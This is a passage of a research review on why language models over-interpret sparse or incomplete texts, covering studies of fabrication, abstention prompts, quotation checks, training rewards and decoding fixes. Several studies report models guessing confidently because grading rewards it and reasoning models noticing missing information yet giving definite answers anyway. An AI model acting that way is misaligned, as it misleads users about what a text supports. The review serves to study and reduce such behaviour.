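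Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, compared questions that ask for a fact missing from the text with questions that assert it. Asked how many settlements the Normans controlled, a model answers that the passage doesn't give the number. Asked for the total population "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants", it answers 4,800. On such passages, the small model Gemma-4-E2B pointed out the missing information 94.7% of the time when asked for it directly and 52.7% of the time when the question asserted it. On maths problems, three small models did so between 11 and 38 percentage points less often when the question asserted the missing fact. Two Qwen models, however, pointed out the missing information in the passages at least 94% of the time with either wording.

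A further experiment suggests why the wording matters. When a model was told that Jones was born in Ohio and asked how much money Jones made, it replied that the problem contained no financial information. When it was told that Jones sold each item for $3, it multiplied by 14 and answered $42. Neither premise had any basis in the original problem, but models objected 8 to 30 points less often to the one they could use in a calculation. Madiraju concludes that models are more reliable at noticing that information is missing than at noticing that the information they have is unsupported.

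Accepting the price can also be reasonable, as Madiraju acknowledges. "Given that" introduces a supposition, and none of the models had been told to reject suppositions. The experiment is therefore more relevant to "Why is Mara so sad?", which supplies a mood, than to "What is Mara feeling?", which only assumes that she has one. Models usually declined to give a number when asked directly about the Normans, even though that question also assumed there was one to find. But Mara's look out of the window might work like the $3 price, by giving a model something to reason from.

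### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can gain points by guessing but can't lose any. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining.

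They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The expected score for answering becomes:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score is above zero exactly when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). Calling Mara sad with 50% confidence has an expected score of 0.5 on an ordinary test, but 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 under this rule. Even after the detail about rain, "curious" has an expected score of only 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should still abstain.

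Under the threshold rule, a well-calibrated model will abstain more often when the text gives it less evidence, but ordinary grading provides no incentive to abstain, however little evidence there is.

Human preferences could also push models toward unsupported inference. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers train reward models to imitate such ratings, then use the reward models to train language models, which pick up the preference.

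Kalai and colleagues explain the incentives well, but they mostly argue about which behaviour scores best and do not compare otherwise identical models trained under different grading rules. The grounding instruction in Mohammadi's pilot also limits how much training can explain. If two sentences in a prompt can stop a model from filling gaps, then gap-filling is a default from training that is easy to override for factual questions.

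It is less certain that the argument extends to moods. A model can't earn credit for abstaining on emotion tests without a "none" option, such as CHIARO, so a model trained to do well on them would learn always to name an emotion. But Kalai and colleagues discuss only questions with right and wrong answers, and a rater can't easily penalise a wrong guess about Mara when no one knows what she feels.

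### Noticing what is missing

A model can't report a gap that it hasn't noticed. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models original poems, number sequences and code changes, along with copies missing about 10% of the lines or numbers, and asked what was missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an average F1 of 71.2%, and GPT-4o reached 42.0%. Additions were much easier to find, with three models reaching an F1 of nearly 99.5% when the researchers instead inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems.

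Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism a model uses to weight different parts of its input. A model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one, because nothing is left in its place. In support of this, scores rose by an average of 35.7% when they marked each missing line with a placeholder.

Madiraju found a similar difference when models checked worked solutions to maths problems. The largest model, Gemma with 26 billion parameters, rejected 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact but only 4.7% of those missing a required step. Accepting some of the incomplete solutions is defensible, since a reader can often work out the missing step from the others.

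The AbsenceBench result most relevant to sparse inputs, however, is that models did worse when fewer lines were missing. If trouble noticing gaps were the main cause of over-interpretation, a detailed passage missing one crucial fact might therefore produce more unsupported inference than a passage with almost no detail. The comparison is loose because a model reading about Mara, unlike one taking AbsenceBench, has no original to compare the passage with. It has to work out what kind of detail would reveal her mood and then notice that the passage contains none.

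A model may also notice the gap and still make an unsupported inference. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), models received a small table with one important field marked as not supplied. The instructions defined missing as unknown, not false, and allowed the models to look up the value. In one case, a Qwen model reasoned that the field could change the answer, then treated the unknown value as a "no" and answered without looking it up. The models in Mohammadi's pilot nearly always recognised gaps in short reference material once they had been told to report them. Failure to notice a gap is therefore a more likely cause of unsupported inference in long documents than in one-line comments.

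### Asking for more than the input contains

Some requests call for more detail than the input contains. If a passage supports three observations about a character and the user asks for eight, at least five will be unsupported unless the model repeats itself or stops early. If the passage had less detail, the same request would leave a larger gap.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, found signs that missing detail leads to more unsupported inference in image descriptions. Models that describe pictures tend to invent objects late in a long answer, which other researchers had attributed to errors building up as the text gets longer. When Zheng and colleagues cropped 500 photographs to about a third of their area, the invented objects appeared earlier in the descriptions. The same happened when the prompt already described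 part of the picture and asked for other details, because in both cases the models ran out of visible objects to describe sooner.

When the researchers gave each model five different prompts about the same picture, about 70% of the inventions were objects that appeared in more than one of the five answers, presumably because the models associated those objects with that kind of scene. A model might likewise call Mara sad every time someone asks, so getting the same answer repeatedly isn't evidence that the passage supports it.

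These experiments used three small, old models and mainly measured where in a description the invented details appeared, not whether there were more of them. Asking for a paragraph about Mara's state of mind could well have the same effect, but Zheng and colleagues tested objects, not emotions.

### When some context is worse than none

Models don't invent things only because they lack information. Giving them some can help, but *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can also do harm. The paper calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. By this standard, the sentence about Mara is insufficient.

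Models abstained less often when they received documents along with a question. Abstention rates fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context makes models more confident.

The drops in abstention alone are weak evidence of that, because many of the documents did answer the question. The figures seem to come from a dataset in which 77.4% of the questions had sufficient context. A model that abstained only when the context was insufficient would have abstained on 22.6% of the questions, which is close to Gemini's rate and well below Claude's.

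*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a later article by two of the same researchers, reports a more telling comparison. The smaller model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any context and 66.1% with insufficient context. Differences in question difficulty can explain at most part of this increase. The second figure covers only the questions for which the documents were insufficient, and these may have been harder. But such questions made up at least 22.6% of each dataset, so even if all of Gemma's wrong answers without context had been to these questions, it would have been wrong on at most 45% of them.

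People also labelled a smaller set of 115 difficult questions. The first three columns of figures below are for the 52 questions with insufficient context, and the last is for the other 63.

| Model | Abstained | Correct | Wrong | Wrong with sufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
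| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 27B | 55.8% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 25.4% |

The correct answers in the third column were also unsupported, since the context didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Adding them to the wrong answers gives unsupported-claim rates of 27% to 50%. On the larger datasets, the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient, because they remembered the answer, inferred a missing step or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question.

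All five models date from 2024, so the rates are probably out of date.

### Length and relevance

These results might suggest that relevance matters and length does not. One short sentence about a train can establish where Ali lives when pages about Parisian architecture would not. When Joren and colleagues raised the limit on supplied documents from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens, almost no more questions became answerable. Detailed course descriptions were no more useful than concise ones for answering questions about skills, and longer phone records did not make GPT-5-nano more careful. Removing earlier parts of a picture story didn't stop models from adding motives either.

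However, length matters when an input contains nothing relevant. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on collections of artificial documents. Some questions were about people or things that were not in the collection, or details missing from a particular document, so any specific answer was a fabrication. The table shows the lowest fabrication rate that each of five models had at any temperature setting.

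| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |

Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated more often with the longer input. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more often than they did at 32,000, though Qwen3 4B's rate barely changed. The documents lacked the answers to these questions at every length, so the missing detail can't account for the increase.

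Roig generated the extra documents from templates, so a larger collection probably also contained more people and records resembling the one in the question, and a model could have taken a detail from one of these. Some models also seem to have been near the limit of what they could handle, since GLM 4.6 got much worse at every kind of question. The experiment started at 32,000 tokens, so it provides little evidence about the difference between one sentence and one page.

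A model can be good at finding answers in a text and still make them up when the text doesn't contain them. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the questions about single documents correctly, yet it fabricated answers to 53% of the unanswerable questions. A model's family predicted its fabrication rate better than its size did, as one would expect if training largely determines whether a model guesses.

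"Relevance" also needs a narrow meaning here, because a text can be on topic without containing the answer. Rashtchian and Juan give the example of a question asking which laboratory's Room 404 supposedly gave its name to the "page not found" error. A paragraph explaining what a 404 error means is on topic but doesn't name the laboratory. They say relevance in this loose sense is the wrong thing to measure. Similarly, a page about Mara's house and her taste in tea would be on topic and would supply plenty of material for a story about her mood, but no evidence of what that mood was.

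Adding detail should therefore help when it bears on the question, but irrelevant text may do nothing or make matters worse. To test this for moods, one could start with a passage that gives clear evidence of a character's feelings, remove that evidence a piece at a time, and replace each piece with neutral text of the same length. A second set would leave out the replacement text. The audit by Zhu and colleagues came closest to this test, but each more detailed record in it was also longer.

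### Facts and emotions

Most of the evidence for these causes comes from facts, numbers and visible objects. Evidence about feelings and motives is thinner:

| Proposed cause | Evidence for moods, emotions or motives |
|---|---|
| Fallback to the prior | Models lean towards particular emotions, and GPT-3.5 found dread in a neutral remark about Monday. Both fit this cause, but neither isolates it. |
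| A question that assumes an answer | Models in MentalLoom committed to explanations far more often when the user asked for an opinion instead of a list, although the episode was the same. |
| Rewards for guessing | None of these studies tested this for emotions. |
| Trouble noticing gaps | Models often gave meanings to meaningless gestures even when they could answer "invalid". They may have missed the lack of evidence, or noticed it and guessed. |
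| Requests that outrun the input | None of these studies tested this for emotions. |

Of the possible causes, the wording of the question has the best support, because the MentalLoom experiment changed the wording and kept the evidence the same. However, it compared two kinds of request that both assumed the friend's behaviour had an explanation.

The coverage formula has no measured values for moods either. To estimate u and a, researchers would first have to agree on which passages support any mood.

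## Remedies compared

The easiest way to reduce over-interpretation is to change the prompt. Mohammadi's grounding instruction nearly eliminated unsupported claims about facts, while the stricter bounded prompt for phone records only reduced overreach. Neither study tested whether a model given such an instruction still draws the inferences that the text supports.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested this in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They inserted invented facts into condensed versions of Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a long cycle of novels and stories, and gave four models 30-question quizzes. Some questions asked for a stated fact, some required an inference from stated facts, and some had no answer in the text.

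Both prompts allowed any answer that the text clearly implied "without adding new assumptions". The "Don't Make It Up" prompt also offered the answer "Not mentioned" for anything the text neither stated nor implied, and prohibited assumptions and "inference beyond the text". The table shows the results for the standard prompt first, then for "Don't Make It Up".

| Model | Unanswerable questions answered anyway | Stated facts correct | Inferences correct |
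|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 25.9% → 10.2% | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.3% → 8.8% | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% → 13.0% | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.8% → 17.6% | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% |

The additions helped GPT-5-mini a lot and DeepSeek somewhat, but made almost no difference to the other two. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer correct answers, especially when the story was as long as the model could accept. At that length, its unsupported answers fell from 27% to 10%, but its correct inferences also fell, from 88% to 68%.

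Whether this is a good trade depends on coverage, the share of questions that the text can answer. If losing a correct inference is as bad as gaining an unsupported answer, the prompt is worth using on stories of mixed length when:

(1 − coverage) × 15.7 > coverage × 3.7

That holds when coverage is below about 81%. For the longest stories, the limit drops to 46%.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

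An instruction to abstain can also fail when the input contains something that looks like an answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small open-weight models the same questions with different sets of five passages. One set did not contain the answer, and another included a passage that Setiawan had edited to support a wrong answer. For a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", Setiawan changed the passage about Tami Lynn to name Anne Archer.

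Given a rule to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information, no model answered more than 1% of the questions whose answer was missing. When one passage contained a planted answer, the models answered 41.6% of the questions on average, compared with 58.2% without the rule. Asking them to reason about the evidence before answering reduced the average only to 37.8%.

The rule accounts for only part of the good result on questions with missing answers. Even without it, the models were told to use only the passages, and their answer form included an "abstain" option. They then answered fewer than 4% of these questions, except for Phi-4-mini, which answered 26.7% on one of the two question sets.

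Most of the failures with planted answers were not over-interpretations either. With the rule, 63% of the answers repeated the planted name, which the edited passage supported. But about a third matched neither the planted answer nor the correct one. Some of these may have been the planted answer in different words, while others had no basis in the passages. Setiawan concludes that such a rule makes models check whether they have enough information, not whether that information is correct. A model that takes Mara's look out of the window as evidence of a mood could pass the same check.

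The rule also made the models answer fewer of the questions that had good evidence, 79.3% instead of 91.7%. A little under half of the answers they no longer gave had been correct.

Setiawan tried a second check, in which the model also answered without any passages and abstained if its two answers conflicted. This cut answers based on misleading passages to 13.3% but discarded about half of the correct answers. It would be a poor remedy for over-interpretation, because an answer given without the passage comes from the model's prior. If that prior favors "sad" for Mara, the check would accept "sad" even when the passage doesn't support it, and reject "curious" even when the passage does.

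### Requiring a quotation

Another remedy is to make the model quote its evidence. Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, used GPT-4o to analyse 167 interviews about diabetes care at 12 American health centres. A search tool found excerpts related to a question, and the model wrote three to five points about them. Each point had to include a one-sentence summary and a quotation, and a script then checked that the quotation was in the transcripts.

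The researchers say that requiring quotations reduced hallucinations, but they give no figure. They compared the results with a person's analysis of the same interviews and found that the model often chose the same quotations but overgeneralised from them. It treated one employee's remark as a description of the whole centre. When a centre's interviews contained little on a topic, the search returned loosely related excerpts and the model treated them as relevant, whereas the human analyst noted why the material was absent. Asking the model for at least three points may have encouraged this.

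The script could confirm that somebody had said the words, but not that the words supported the summary. A model could likewise quote "looked out of the window" as evidence that Mara is sad. The words are in the text, but they are evidence of sadness only if sad characters look out of windows more often than bored or curious ones do. Similarly, a quotation can show that Debbie reached for her phone, but not whether she did so out of curiosity, out of loneliness or to check the time.

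A quotation is still useful because it lets a reader quickly see how little evidence supports a claim. Ronaghi and colleagues used the model's points mainly to find relevant passages and often went back to the transcripts before drawing conclusions.

### Training models to abstain

Developers could also train models to abstain, but some common kinds of training make them abstain less. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They made some of these by deleting the information before the final question in maths and science problems.

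They also found that two reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were based on. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave definite final answers. In a separate comparison of successive versions of one model, training after the initial stage improved abstention on most kinds of question but made it worse when the context lacked a necessary detail, which is the case most like a sparse input. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

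Newer results are similar. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared six model families and found that reasoning training widened the gap between answering and abstaining. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning effort.

These models often notice that something is missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that they identified the gap within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on. The researchers therefore trained four small models with a reward for stopping:

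reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × share of the reasoning after the gap is first mentioned

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model mentions the gap in the fifth of 20 sentences. It scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625 if it eventually abstains, 0.125 if it makes up an answer, and 1 if it abstains right after the fifth sentence. This training raised the models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions by about 17.5 percentage points and lowered their accuracy on answerable ones by about 3 points.

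Training can also make the effect of a good instruction permanent. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) started with a two-sentence instruction to answer if the given information is sufficient and abstain if it is not. They then trained the model, without this instruction, to imitate the word probabilities of an unchanged copy that had it. They used only one training question, which asked for the cost of a phone call but left out the initial rate.

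| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| With the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| After training on one question | 86.1% | 87.1% |

The improvement extended to history and graduate-level science. It disappeared when Li and Gu put the missing phone rate back into the training question, so it seems to have depended on the rate being missing. But for the smallest model they tested, the instruction worked better than the training.

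In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models guess because grading rewards it. Arora and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and an amount c in between for abstaining. A model therefore scores higher on average by abstaining when its probability of being right is below c. Standard training with this reward could produce a model that always abstained, so they changed the training objective to keep some incentive to solve problems. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

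Those problems included all the information needed to solve them but were too hard for the model. The training also depended on a program that could check each answer, and no program can check a guess about Mara's mood. Developers could instead reward the model for abstaining on passages where careful readers agree that the text doesn't support inferring a mood, though they would need to collect those readers' judgements first.

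### Suppressing unsupported claims as the model writes

Calibration adjusts a model's emotion labels after it has answered. Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs*, intervene while the model is still writing. Their method, called HMER, is for multimodal models, which process video and sound as well as text, and it needs no further training. It uses a measure called the emotion hallucination rate:

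emotion hallucination rate = unsupported claims / all claims

One language model splits an answer into separate claims, and judge models check each claim against the video clip. The claims may be about perception, such as a facial expression or tone of voice, or about psychology, such as a first impression of someone's feelings or a conclusion about them. On 100 samples, the automatic scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of three experts.

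HMER then works through the answer one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts a sentence, and the evaluator finds unsupported claims in it, such as "her tone is aggressive".
2. HMER stores the tokens that express those claims. It also stores the scores that the model gave to every other token it could have chosen at the same points.
3. For each token in the vocabulary, HMER takes the highest stored score and converts these scores into weights that add up to one. "Hostile" may therefore get a high weight too, if the model nearly chose it instead of "aggressive".
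4. The model rewrites the sentence with adjusted scores: new score = old score − 50 × p × w. Here p is the probability that the model currently gives the token, and w is the token's weight.
5. HMER repeats the correction up to three times and keeps the version with the lowest hallucination rate. Only that version becomes part of the context for the next sentence.

Suppose "sad" has a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 0.6. Its score falls by 15, which practically rules it out. If "calm" has a probability of 0.3 and a weight of 0.02, its score falls by only 0.3.

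The method lowered the hallucination rate for all three models tested:

| Model | All claims | Perception | Conclusions about emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectGPT | 32.4% → 23.5% | 47.6% → 28.1% | 22.2% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16.1% → 12.8% | 14.0% → 9.1% | 12.6% → 11.9% |
| R1-Omni | 41.3% → 31.5% | 42.2% → 30.1% | 46.0% → 39.6% |

For AffectGPT and Qwen2.5-Omni, the conclusions, which are the claims most like "Mara is sad", hardly improved. The same evaluator chose the sentences and scored the results, so some of the improvement may only reflect the evaluator's preferences. But the models' emotion labels also matched human reference labels slightly better, with F1 rising by 0.7 to 3.0 points, so those preferences probably don't explain all of the improvement.

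An earlier paper, *EmotionHallucer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025), proposed a framework that gives models extra knowledge about emotion and the type of input. When Zeng and colleagues tested this framework, it lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's rate to 12.1%, slightly lower than with HMER, but raised R1-Omni's to 45.7%.

HMER is also slow, taking an average of 157 seconds with up to three corrections. It needs the model's scores for every token, which users of closed models usually can't get. Zeng and colleagues add that HMER can make answers too cautious. AffectGPT first labeled a remark about somebody's career as proud or confident. After correction, it described the speaker as neutral and answered that it could not determine a specific emotion. If the clip gave no clear sign of a feeling, the corrected answer is better.

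### A rewritten prompt

Most users can't retrain a model or change its token scores, but they can change their question. Suppose someone asks, "What is Mara feeling, and why?" The revised question below is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

> Read this sentence: "Mara put the cup down and looked out of the window." Then fill in three fields.
>
> Observation: State what the sentence reports about Mara, without interpreting it.
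>
> Quotation: Copy the words that bear on her mood, or write "none".
>
> Inference: Name a mood only if those words clearly suggest it. You may use ordinary knowledge about people. If the words fit several moods about equally well, write "not stated or clearly suggested".

A good answer would report Mara's two actions and write "not stated or clearly suggested" in the last field. For a sentence about the woman who learns of a death at the nursing home, the last field of the same form should be "sad".

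The evidence for the "not stated" option comes mainly from the "Don't Make It Up" prompt, which reduced GPT-5-mini's unsupported answers by more than half. That prompt also prohibited assumptions, so the option may not account for the whole reduction. The option includes the words "or clearly suggested" because a plain "not stated" would also apply to the woman in the nursing home if the story never named her feeling. Even a well-worded option may not be enough, since models in the body-language test often did not choose "invalid" when it was the correct answer.

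The quotation field is based on the work of Ronaghi and colleagues, who offer only their own impression as evidence that it reduces unsupported claims. The field allows "none" because the sentence may not contain any evidence to quote.

Observation and inference have separate fields because a model can be reliable about one and not the other. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong in 5.7% of its perceptual claims and 18.9% of its psychological ones. Some models that specialise in emotion, including AffectGPT, were wrong more often in their perceptual claims than in their psychological ones. Separate fields make either kind of error easier to find, but these results do not show that the fields would prevent it.

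### What caution costs

A model could avoid over-interpretation entirely by repeating only what a text states. But then it could not conclude that Barb is not going to the party, or even that Mara had been holding the cup. People who ask about a text often want these inferences, because they can read the explicit statements themselves.

The remedies tested so far cost much less than that, but the cost varies. The table shows how many percentage points each one added to or took from a model's score:

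| Remedy | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't Make It Up", GPT-5-mini, all lengths | +15.7 | −3.7 |
| "Don't Make It Up", GPT-5-mini, longest stories | +17.0 | −20.0 |
| Two-sentence instruction, Qwen3-4B | +27.8 | −0.3 |
| Training on one question, Qwen3-4B | +39.1 | −3.5 |
| Reward for stopping, four small models | about +17.5 | about −3 |

These figures can't be used to rank the remedies, because the models and questions differ. Only the first two rows measure inferences from a story, and even those inferences had answers a grader could check. The losses could be larger for moods, where a cautious model may have trouble telling a feeling the text strongly suggests from one that is merely compatible with it. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili expect a milder instruction to preserve more correct answers and allow more fabricated ones, but they did not test one.

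When the user wants ideas about a character, asking for several possible readings may be better than abstention. In MentalLoom, models seldom favoured one explanation when the user asked for a list. But a list can obscure the fact that the evidence favours one reading. If Barb answers an invitation with "I have to work", she is declining, and a model that treats her coming and her staying away as equally likely has misunderstood her.
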